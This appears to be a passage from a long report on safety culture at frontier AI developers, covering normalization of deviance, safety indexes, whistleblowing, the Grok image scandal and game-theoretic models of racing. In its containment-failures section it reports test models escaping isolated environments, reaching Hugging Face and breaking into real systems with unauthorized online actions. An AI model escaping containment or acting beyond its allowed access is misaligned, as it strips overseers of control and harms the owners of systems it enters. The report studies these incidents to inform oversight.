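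### What three disasters can show

Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them exhaustively. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works, but not how often it ends in failure. Suppose ten companies in an industry had disasters, and all ten showed the four mechanisms beforehand. A company that shows the mechanisms has a 50% chance of disaster if 20 companies in the industry showed them, but a 1% chance if 1,000 did. Case studies of the ten disasters can't show which figure is correct.

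A review of 33 studies found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, including oil, rail and healthcare. This makes it more likely that AI developers drift too, but it also suggests that drift is common and that most organizations survive it. Research on high-reliability organizations is biased toward success, because researchers picked organizations with good records, and some of those may simply have been lucky.

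The analogy fits some mechanisms better than others. Production pressure is easy to see in AI companies. "Erosion" of independent oversight fits less well, because aviation had a regulator whose independence could erode, while AI developers have written and enforced most of their own rules from the start. Barkett and colleagues point out that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They doubt that awareness is enough but admit this is hard to verify.

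They propose a way to tell drift from learning. A company that is learning would be expected to change its safety policy when new safety evidence appears, while one that is normalizing deviance would be expected to loosen its policy in response to competitors' actions. Researchers could code every revision of every developer's framework and compare the dates with those of new evidence and competitors' actions.

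Nobody seems to have done this yet, and the examples already described support both explanations. OpenAI tightened security around Astra within days of worrying test results, which looks like learning. But the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model refers explicitly to competition, as do several developers' weakened pledges to pause. The two explanations will be hard to separate, because a rival's new model adds competitive pressure and also provides new evidence about what models can do. A company can also cite a safety reason for a change it wanted anyway.

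### Why nobody can install a safety culture

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something engineers can install, like an operating system. A developer that looks for a remedy in a training course or a new committee may be making this mistake. The researchers argue that the AI industry pays too much attention to the quality of individual components, when accidents often come from the way people, incentives and working components interact.

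In their account, culture determines which actions people regard as legitimate. For example, a junior pilot can take over from a senior one in an emergency if the airline has made clear that this is allowed. Such permission has little effect unless the organization has decided in advance to accept the consequences. A safety researcher may be free to object to a release, but her objection will stop it only if the company has agreed beforehand that such objections are decisive. Otherwise she has to win the argument each time, usually close to a launch date.

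Appointing an official critic has the same limitation. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member who played devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew the dissent was not sincere. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some real influence over the decision.

They also describe how an organization can keep a control while removing its purpose. When a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, the department changed an important assumption in its model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen and the bank collapsed. An AI developer could do something similar by redefining a capability threshold after a model crossed it. The developer would still run every test in its framework, and every model would pass.

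Barkett and colleagues recommend giving safety staff a reporting line separate from the managers who want to launch, and requiring written answers to the staff's objections. They also recommend that teams imagine, before each release, how it could end in disaster. These measures are sensible, but a company could carry out all of them without letting them affect its decisions. A record of objections that changed an expensive decision would be better evidence of a healthy culture.

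### Grading nine companies

Outsiders can rarely see such a record, so attempts to compare developers rely on what the companies publish. The most prominent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. They organized it under 37 indicators in six areas.

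Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. They used written descriptions of each grade but decided for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades. It also scored each company's whistleblowing policy.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
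|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its table gives a C. The C seems right, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the index rounds the other companies' scores down.

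The index criticizes companies whose leaders can ignore their safety advisers. It recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases, and that xAI has no defined decision-maker or oversight body.

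The index is a weak measure of safety culture, however, and the institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue culture. Only one of the 37 indicators directly covers whether employees feel able to raise concerns. Like the SaferAI scores, the grades depend on what companies choose to disclose. Some indicators reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute, by answering its survey or endorsing a 2025 statement it organized against building superintelligence. The index also uses indicators from SaferAI to grade safety frameworks, so its agreement with SaferAI's ranking is not independent confirmation.

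Outsiders may also have less information than before. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score in a university-led index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New criteria and newly included companies may account for part of the fall.

A survey of employees would measure culture more directly. The institute's standard for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No frontier developer appears to have published one. In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition as its latest, so its published grades do not reflect the events of that July and August.

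### Channels for people who see something wrong

An employee is often the first to learn that a control has stopped working, and sometimes the only one willing to report it. Internal whistleblowing channels let employees bypass a manager who doesn't want to hear about the problem. At the time of the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta described theirs in the survey.

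The institute scored the policies on 29 points drawn mostly from international standards and gave a zero wherever it found no information. The two published policies have nearly opposite gaps. Anthropic's lets employees exchange messages with an investigator anonymously, while OpenAI's scored zero on this. OpenAI's promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and offers a separate route for complaints about senior executives, and Anthropic's scored zero on both. Without a separate route, a complaint about a weakened safeguard could go to the executives who may have weakened it.

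All nine companies scored zero on checking for retaliation during the year after an investigation, and on publishing measures of whether their reporting channels work. Outsiders cannot tell how many reports these channels receive, or whether any report has led a company to restore a safeguard.

A good policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Meta scored 4.7 for its policy but obtained an arbitration order that exposes a former director to a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks a non-disparagement agreement. In January 2026 OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned feature for erotic conversations. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denied. The index found no publicly reported case of retaliation at Anthropic since the summer of 2025, and the company said in 2024 that it would not use non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. This is mildly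 encouraging, but there would also be no reported cases if a company had effectively silenced people.

Internal channels are of little use when the person at the top already knows about the problem and approves of it. An employee then has to go to a regulator or the press, and what happens to her depends largely on the law.

### Safety staff who leave or change teams

People who resign sometimes explain what they saw. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future models, wrote when he left in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The following year, two watchdog groups collected similar complaints about OpenAI from legal documents, press reports and insiders (Fortune, 2025). BISI's *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety* describes the departure of the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team in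 February 2026.

Departures are weak evidence about any particular control. People also leave because they are tired, have made enough money or have a better offer, and satisfied employees rarely publish letters saying so. A watchdog's collection of complaints has the same bias. As Barkett and colleagues suggest, the accounts are more useful in aggregate, if people who left at different times independently describe the same decline.

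Reorganizations are also ambiguous. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* sets out the case for this change. A central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them. Biology and cybersecurity specialists who work alongside the engineers building the models may notice problems sooner and get them fixed more easily.

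But those specialists may then answer to managers with launch dates to meet, the arrangement Barkett and colleagues blame for NASA's failure. The first evidence is fairly reassuring. About two weeks after the reports, OpenAI placed Astra in its highest cybersecurity category, which brought cost and delay. However, OpenAI had begun that assessment before the reports appeared, and Astra was receiving unusual attention. A better test would be a less prominent model whose results fall close to a threshold.

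### Grok and the undressing of real people

The clearest recent case of a missing safeguard came at the end of December 2025, when users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to alter photographs of real women to make them appear undressed or in bikinis. Grok did so and posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days. The two counts used different definitions. The campaign group did not examine users' prompts, so it could not tell how many of the images altered photographs of real people without their consent.

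The Washington Post reported that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. According to CNN's sources, Elon Musk, who runs the company, complained about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal. Three members of the safety staff announced they were leaving around the same time. These accounts rely on unnamed insiders, but the expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

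On 9 January, X limited the feature in public replies to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify, but subscribers could still make the same images, and people could still use Grok's separate app. About five days later, X said it had blocked Grok on the network from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images where they were illegal.

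Reuters then had nine reporters test Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests, even though the reporters often said the person pictured had not consented. Later that month, it did so for 29 of 43. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all refused the same kinds of request from Reuters.

Since rival companies could train their models to refuse, the difference probably lay in what xAI wanted and how many people it had assigned to the problem. AISI found something similar for jailbreaks, where a company's effort explained more than its model's capability did. If CNN's account is right, Musk thought there were too many restrictions, and nobody at xAI had slowly stopped noticing a risk. That is closer to the amoral calculator model than to normalization of deviance. Better reporting channels would not have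 helped much, because the reports would have ended up with Musk.

### The containment failures of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had much larger safety teams than xAI and still lost control of their models during tests. These incidents, which were not misuse, show how the two companies treat an exception to their own safeguards. Both had switched off cyber safeguards for a legitimate reason, to measure what the models could do. As with the drug company's exemption, safety then depended on the remaining controls.

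In July, models at OpenAI broke out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they exploited flaws in infrastructure shared across the research operation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were escaping from their test environments. These signs resemble the O-ring erosion, which was a real warning even though it had not yet caused a disaster.

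OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also concludes that the guardrails in the company's public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI therefore had a control that could have raised the alarm, but was not using it to monitor its own experiments. Developers usually see customers as the main source of danger, so research systems could end up with weaker monitoring than an ordinary ChatGPT account.

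Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside supplier had misconfigured a test environment, which gave Claude models access to the internet. The models then broke into real computer systems in three incidents. In a separate incident, AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

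The delay in detection is more worrying than the misconfiguration. The first incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Casar's office is a critic of Anthropic, but the dates come from the company's own answers. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure. The delay also shows a limit of the index, which gave Anthropic the best governance grade of any company based on evidence collected up to June, when the first break-in was still undiscovered.

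On the other hand, OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted Anthropic to start its review. Airline crews have long been able to report mistakes without punishment so that other airlines can learn from them, and Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI. In this case a public announcement served the same purpose, but Anthropic could have started its review months earlier if developers routinely shared their near misses.

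Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks and that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. The main organizational changes address what went wrong fairly directly.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did not act on early warnings | A central process for responding to incidents, with better alerts |
| OpenAI's test systems were easier to escape than it had assumed | Tighter network access and regular automated attempts to break in |
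| Anthropic's supplier misconfigured a test | New rules for outside testers and stronger containment |
| Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning | Tests that deliberately imitate the faulty setup |

One of Anthropic's new tests gives a model a hacking exercise that it cannot solve within the rules, to see whether it breaks them. Anthropic concedes that it is still difficult to find the most worrying behaviour before release. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside view. Anthropic was still planning a review by METR in early September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

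These changes came within weeks of embarrassing incidents, when safety staff find it easiest to get money and attention. If Vaughan was right, the harder period will come after a long stretch without incidents. ITPro reports that Anthropic has lent 150 product engineers to security work. The number still doing that work after a year without incidents will be better evidence of the company's culture than the decision to send them.

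## Why competition could weaken safeguards: the theory

Some of the pressure on a developer's safety staff comes from rival developers. Economists and AI researchers have modelled competitive pressure for more than a decade, mostly to study companies that skimp on safety in a race to build more powerful AI. Much of their reasoning also applies to safeguards against misuse, but some of their results do not.

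### Who pays for strict safeguards and who benefits

Strict safeguards delay a model's release because the developer must finish testing first. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers at the "economic frontier", defined by the quality and price of their models, rose from two to eight in three years, and that developers typically stay there for only a few months. If a new model would lead the market for four months, another month of testing would shorten that lead by a quarter.

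A developer loses customers whose requests it refuses. It needs people to vet applicants and investigate accounts, and computing power for safety work. Safety research uses the same chips as capability research and customer service (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). A company also gives up revenue when it decides not to build a product, such as a facial recognition system that governments could use to suppress political speech (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*).

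Most of the benefit of a developer's safeguards goes to people outside the company. Someone who would have caught an engineered virus, or whose hospital would have lost its computers, usually isn't a customer and pays the developer nothing for preventing the attack. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality and expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

Even a company that is liable for all the harm it causes can pay no more than it is worth. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of enabling an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $100 million.

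### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers sell similar models, and each chooses between strict and lax safeguards. If both are strict, each earns 10. A lax developer takes 4 from a strict rival, because it releases sooner and serves customers the rival refuses. If both are lax, neither takes anything from the other. Any lax developer also bears an expected liability L from lawsuits, fines and lost reputation. The numbers are invented. The table shows what one developer earns.

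| Own safeguards | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 6 |
| Lax | 14 − L | 10 − L |

If the rival is strict, a developer does better by being lax when 14 − L is more than 10. If the rival is lax, the developer does better by being lax when 10 − L is more than 6. Both conditions hold whenever L is below 4, so being lax is then better whatever the rival does.

At L = 2, both developers choose lax safeguards and earn 8 each, although they would earn 10 each if both stayed strict. A developer that switched back to strict safeguards alone would earn only 6. At L = 5, a lax developer would earn 9 against a strict rival and 5 against a lax one, while a strict developer would earn 10 and 6. Both developers therefore choose strict safeguards and earn 10 each.

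At L = 0, both developers are lax and still earn 10 each. The public bears the whole cost, and the developers have no financial reason to want this to change.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. A developer has more reason to be strict if it trusts its rival to be strict, if both gain more from being strict together, if it loses less when the rival turns out to be lax, if it gains less by exploiting a strict rival, and if both suffer more when both are lax. A higher L reduces the gain from exploiting a strict rival and increases the harm when both are lax.

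Trust alone would not help in this game. If the rival is strict with probability p, a developer earns 6 + 4p on average by being strict and 10 + 4p − L by being lax. The gain from being lax is 4 − L for any value of p, so at L = 2 even a developer certain that its rival would be strict would choose to be lax.

However, developers face this choice again with every new model, and repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose they play the game every quarter at L = 2, and each stays strict until it catches the other being lax, after which both stay lax permanently. A developer that cheats gains 2 each quarter until its rival finds out, then loses 2 each quarter afterwards. If the rival finds out after one quarter, cheating isn't worthwhile for a developer that values next quarter's profit at least 50% as much as this quarter's. If the rival takes a year to find out, that threshold rises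 to 84%.

Most companies would meet either condition, which is a reason for optimism. But lax safeguards can be hard to see from outside, especially when a developer exempts just one customer. The threat is also weaker against a developer that expects to be so far ahead in a year that its rival's response won't matter.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

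The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

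s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows every team's capability. Their formulas give the following results for μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
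|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, because losing hurts more. Adding teams usually has the same effect. When capabilities are unknown, for example, each of five teams expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it rarely bears the consequences of its own low safety. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take large risks and the strongest of five is rarely weak.

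Surprisingly, the theory implies that the race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close also cuts safety. Teams without this information choose a level of safety that suits the average case.

Taken literally, the older model would be an argument against developers publishing their test results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms have more trouble sustaining a slow pace when each can hide its latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in the older model choose their safety once and can't react to one another. Frontier developers release several models a year and revise their policies often, so the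 newer model seems closer to their situation.

### Economic models from 2026

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continuously choose their speed while safety advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. If it is intermediate, both may race or both may slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

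As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose that two firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both advance only as fast as safety does. Even if the firms could decide together, they would prefer the slower pace only if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 10% a year. Below that level, the extra growth outweighs the danger for them, although the public might see it very differently.

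*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. With more competitors, each firm spends a larger share on speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do more harm than good. One of the economists explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

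The same model suggests that a firm can gain by credibly committing to caution, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. Gan is less hopeful about one firm acting alone. In Gan's scenario, three developers race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they spend on capability research would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one developer adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

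Gan also separates two motives for racing: developers want the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's hypothetical scenario, the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common limit, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, and set the strength of competition so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. The model is therefore not evidence that real developers race this hard.

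There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to their opponent's previous choices and were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Players in an experiment risk much less than a company does and have no safety team to challenge their choices, but the result suggests that developers that have just lost a lead are worth watching.

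### Better safeguards and riskier releases

A developer with better safeguards may decide that it can now release a more dangerous model. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring this problem, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the tool. In the underlying model, a developer can get more performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also lets developers push performance further to beat their rivals. Economists call this risk compensation, and in the model it can cancel the breakthrough's entire benefit.

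The same could happen with misuse. Suppose a better classifier halves an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards, and the developer then feels able to release a model that gives twice the uplift. Legitimate users would have a better model, but the expected number of attacks would stay the same, because the two changes cancel out in the working formula for misuse risk.

Risk compensation cannot occur at a developer that already releases the most capable model it can build. The developer has no performance to add, so any improvement in its safeguards reduces risk. Surprisingly, this means small safety improvements may help most at the least cautious companies. In the theoretical model, a safety improvement can also raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions.

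### How well the models fit misuse

Most of these models describe accidents, in which a developer builds something it can't control and usually suffers too. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, the risk falls on the developer that cuts corners, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster ends both firms' profits. Misuse may harm the developer much less. A company whose model helped a gang defraud pensioners could keep selling it, so the prospect of losses would give the company less reason for restraint than in these models.

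Misuse also depends on rivals' access rules, since attackers can go to the laxest provider. In the earlier two-developer game at L = 2, if both developers care about harm to the public, each counts a loss of 3 from accidents for every lax developer, including itself. Attackers need only one lax developer, so each counts the loss of 3 from misuse once, whether one developer is lax or both are.

| Own safeguards, then rival's | Earnings, accidents | Earnings, misuse |
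|---|---|---|
| Strict, strict | 10 | 10 |
| Lax, strict | 9 | 9 |
| Strict, lax | 3 | 3 |
| Lax, lax | 2 | 5 |

When the risk is accidents, a developer that cares this much stays strict whatever its rival does. When the risk is misuse, strict safeguards protect no one if the rival is lax, and the developer still loses customers by keeping them. Strictness is therefore the better choice only if the developer thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be strict too.

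This version exaggerates the difference, because not every attacker goes to the laxest provider. But it shows how concern for the public can fail to make developers guard against misuse, even though it would be enough to make them guard against accidents. A developer can honestly say that its restraint would achieve little, and if its rivals reason the same way, they will all be lax.

Having more developers also increases the chance that at least one lacks strict safeguards. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's safety matters, but an attacker can use any model that is good enough, even if it isn't the best. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping strict safeguards, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two developers and 43% with eight.

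In Gan's model, if all developers published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace of a common limit. Gan interprets the danger as AI that escapes its developers' control. Publication could increase the risk of misuse, however, because it would remove the access controls if it extended to model weights.

In other respects, misuse is an easier problem than the one in the theoretical models. In those models, safety slows development or takes resources from it, but a developer can restrict who uses a finished AI model while its researchers work on the next one. Safeguards are also getting cheaper, and the classifiers that use a probe are an example. If cheaper and more accurate safeguards reduced the gain from laxity in the two-developer game from 4 to 1.5, a liability of 2 would be enough to keep both developers strict.

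### What pushes towards stricter safeguards

Companies in other industries also profit from being first, and many still sell safe products. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

Liability raises L directly. If laxity causes expected harm of 40 and courts make the developer pay a tenth of it, L is 4 and the advantage of laxity disappears. The developer's share could be much smaller in cases of misuse, because a victim would have to find out that the attacker had used a model, and which one.

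Business customers can also pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer questions. The agencies lose money when the chatbot gives bad legal advice, so they will pay more for a safer model. This gives the developer a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for the mistakes. But it may invest too little, because it has to share the gain with its customers. Suppose extra safety training costs 6 and saves the agencies 10, but the developer can raise its fees by only 5. It won't do the training, although the industry as a whole would gain 4.

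Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult or mislead its customers, but it has little reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a virus, and it may object if the safeguards interrupt its own work. Civitas Institute argues that a competitive market can favour safer AI if customers understand the risks of each product, and that their understanding is arguably improving. This argument is more convincing for harm to customers than for harm to people outside the market.

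Fear of damaging its reputation can discourage a developer from being lax if people are likely to find out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) assumes that an unsafe developer may be exposed and lose all its benefits from the market. If a developer could earn 14 by being lax and 10 by being strict, it would do better on average by being strict if the chance of exposure were above 29%. Few companies lose all their customers after a scandal, though, so in practice the chance would have to be higher to make strictness the better choice.

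*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that fear of regulation works similarly. But if one developer's scandal would bring costly rules for the whole industry, each developer has an incentive to leave the work of preventing scandals to the others. The University of Chicago article concludes, more hopefully, that companies may sincerely want rules that bind everyone, because such rules let them be careful without falling behind.

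Developers may also care about more than money. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit, though they don't find this plausible. They warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a developer that expects its rivals to care only about profit has less reason to trust them.

Finally, a developer with a large enough lead can give up some of it to be more cautious. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to complete safety. At that level, the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake. When enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one that is 0.8 ahead chooses 0.8. This is encouraging for preventing misuse, because a developer's own controls matter most while it is ahead.

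The hope of such a lead also drives developers to race, but it may be partly mistaken. Lawfare published an argument that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy new knowledge, and that AI products have few of the network effects that protect a dominant company. If that is right, being first is worth less than developers think, and they have less to lose by being careful. But competition can still put pressure on safety when the leaders are close together. A developer three weeks ahead cannot spend an extra month on testing and still release first, while one four months ahead can.

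## What developers have done under competition

If the theory is right, developers should loosen their safeguards when rivals are close and take more care when they are well ahead. Since 2023 the leading developers have weakened several safety promises, but they have also delayed or withheld some of their strongest models. Competition is one possible reason for each decision, but a developer may also have learned something about the risk, found a safeguard too expensive, responded to politics or wanted good publicity.

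### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out what the company would do if a model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards that it could not yet provide. ASL-3 was meant for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could begin with quicker substitutes, such as blocking certain answers. If those fell short, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not protect them. It would also stop training any equally capable model until its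 security met the ASL-3 standard.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and put the world at serious risk, because Anthropic's model would add little to the danger. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the general commitment to pause, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe as covering both development and deployment. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on what rivals do and apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

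| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| Strong evidence that one rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
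| Rivals are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The burden of proof matters here. If Anthropic merely suspects that it is ahead, it has not promised to wait.

The change affected protection against misuse less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic still promises to keep ASL-3 protections on models that can help make known chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as its original ones. For novel weapons, it promises equally strong protections across more uses. Anthropic believes the industry needs a higher standard for novel weapons, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model or steal its weights. Meeting that standard would probably require RAND's security level 4, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet it alone.

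Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and no single company could meet the strictest requirements, such as stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

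Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for competition it expected. The burden of the safeguards also seems important, because the company kept those it had found manageable and made the more demanding ones conditional. Better knowledge of the danger is a poor explanation for the change. By Anthropic's own account, its models now passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, which would have been a reason to tighten the policy. The company had learned that its thresholds were hard to apply.

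In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi gives the company credit for announcing the change before acting on it. But he argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements harder. The damage to trust matters for misuse because, in the game described earlier, a developer that cares about the public stays strict only if it thinks its rival probably will too.

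Anthropic partly replaced its binding rules with public goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. One goal was to develop an automated method that was at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. A goal without legal or contractual force can therefore improve safeguards, at least when it doesn't conflict with a launch.

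### Policy changes close to a release

Anthropic made some of its smaller revisions shortly before releasing a model they affected. In 2023, it had promised to define ASL-4, the set of safeguards after ASL-3, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one included capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current policy did not include the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised.

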